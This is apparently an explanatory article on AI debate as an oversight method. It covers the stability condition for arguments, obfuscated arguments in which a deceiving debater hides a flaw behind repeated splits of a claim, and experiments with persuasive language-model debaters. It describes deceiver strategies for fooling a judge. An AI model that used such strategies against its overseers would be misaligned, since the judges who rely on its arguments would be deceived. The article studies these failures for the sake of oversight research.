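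The protocol is harder on honest provers. If all 20 steps of an argument are true, a dishonest estimator can still assign each one a 5% chance of being false. No single estimate looks very wrong, but the doubts add up to 100%, so the estimator can claim that the conclusion is false.

To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to be stable. If each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In the 20-step chain, ρ is 20, because a 5% chance of error at each step can add up to 100%. If an argument instead relies on many studies, two-thirds of which find that a drug works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

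Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when ρ is much smaller than the number of steps in each round, the protocol takes less work than checking the full argument. That could help with the drug studies, but not with a chain in which every step is essential. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the prover loses and the judge rejects the answer. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but it could make the protocol much less useful. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to check reliably.

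The proof also assumes that the final human judgement is correct. A July 2026 revision fixes an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. Even with a sound proof, the protocol's value depends on how many real questions have stable arguments, and finding that out would require trying it.

### Would honest debaters keep up?

A common defence of using human deceivers is that skill helps both sides. A superhuman deceiver would face an equally capable honest opponent, so the weakness of human deceivers may not matter much.

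Experiments with language models provide some support. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models had a larger advantage when they defended correct answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates on 100 school mathematics problems, where more persuasive models gained more from arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, but they found no such trend in consultancies. Their test was small, with only five versions of the debater and one small model as the judge, and the researchers caution that the trend may not continue with superhuman systems.

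In both experiments, a capable honest debater could find the deceiver's mistake by rereading a story or redoing a calculation. But in an obfuscated argument, a flaw can be much easier to hide than to find. Each time the deceiver splits a claim in two, the honest debater's chance of following the faulty branch halves, so after ten splits it is about one in a thousand. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily change that, since a stronger deceiver can hide the flaw in a harder problem.

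The defence therefore works when the honest side can check the deceiver's steps. The NYU experiments can't support it for questions where the honest side can't check them, because every story was short enough to check.

### If people can break a protocol, could a stronger system?

Human deceivers can at least expose a bad protocol, because if people can defeat it, a stronger system presumably could too. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI argued that if researchers can't get human experts to give helpful answers, they will probably also struggle with superhuman AI systems. They were much less sure that success with people would carry over to superhuman debaters.

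The reasoning is convincing when a deceiver wins with a strategy that the honest side can't answer, because a more capable system could copy the strategy and probably use it on harder questions. It is less convincing when the protocol fails because someone else made a mistake, as happened in many of the NYU debates that deceivers won. The NYU group's 2023 result was also more encouraging than its two from 2022, which is a reason not to give up too soon.

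Some protocols also rely on things that people can't do. Barnes and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to cross-examine a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy wouldn't have seen the later arguments, so it couldn't change a definition to suit them. Researchers can easily save a copy of a language model, but not of a person.

In experiments with people, researchers tried to get the same effect by returning to an earlier round whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer. This relied on some good faith, because a dishonest debater who was about to lose could keep sending the debate back. A protocol like this might work with AI systems even if it fails with people.

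When a deceiver wins, it matters whether a more skilled honest debater could have won instead. The debate about the two pipes is stronger evidence against debate as a method than most of the NYU losses, because Barnes couldn't find the flaw in a dishonest argument she had written herself, though a better physicist might have.
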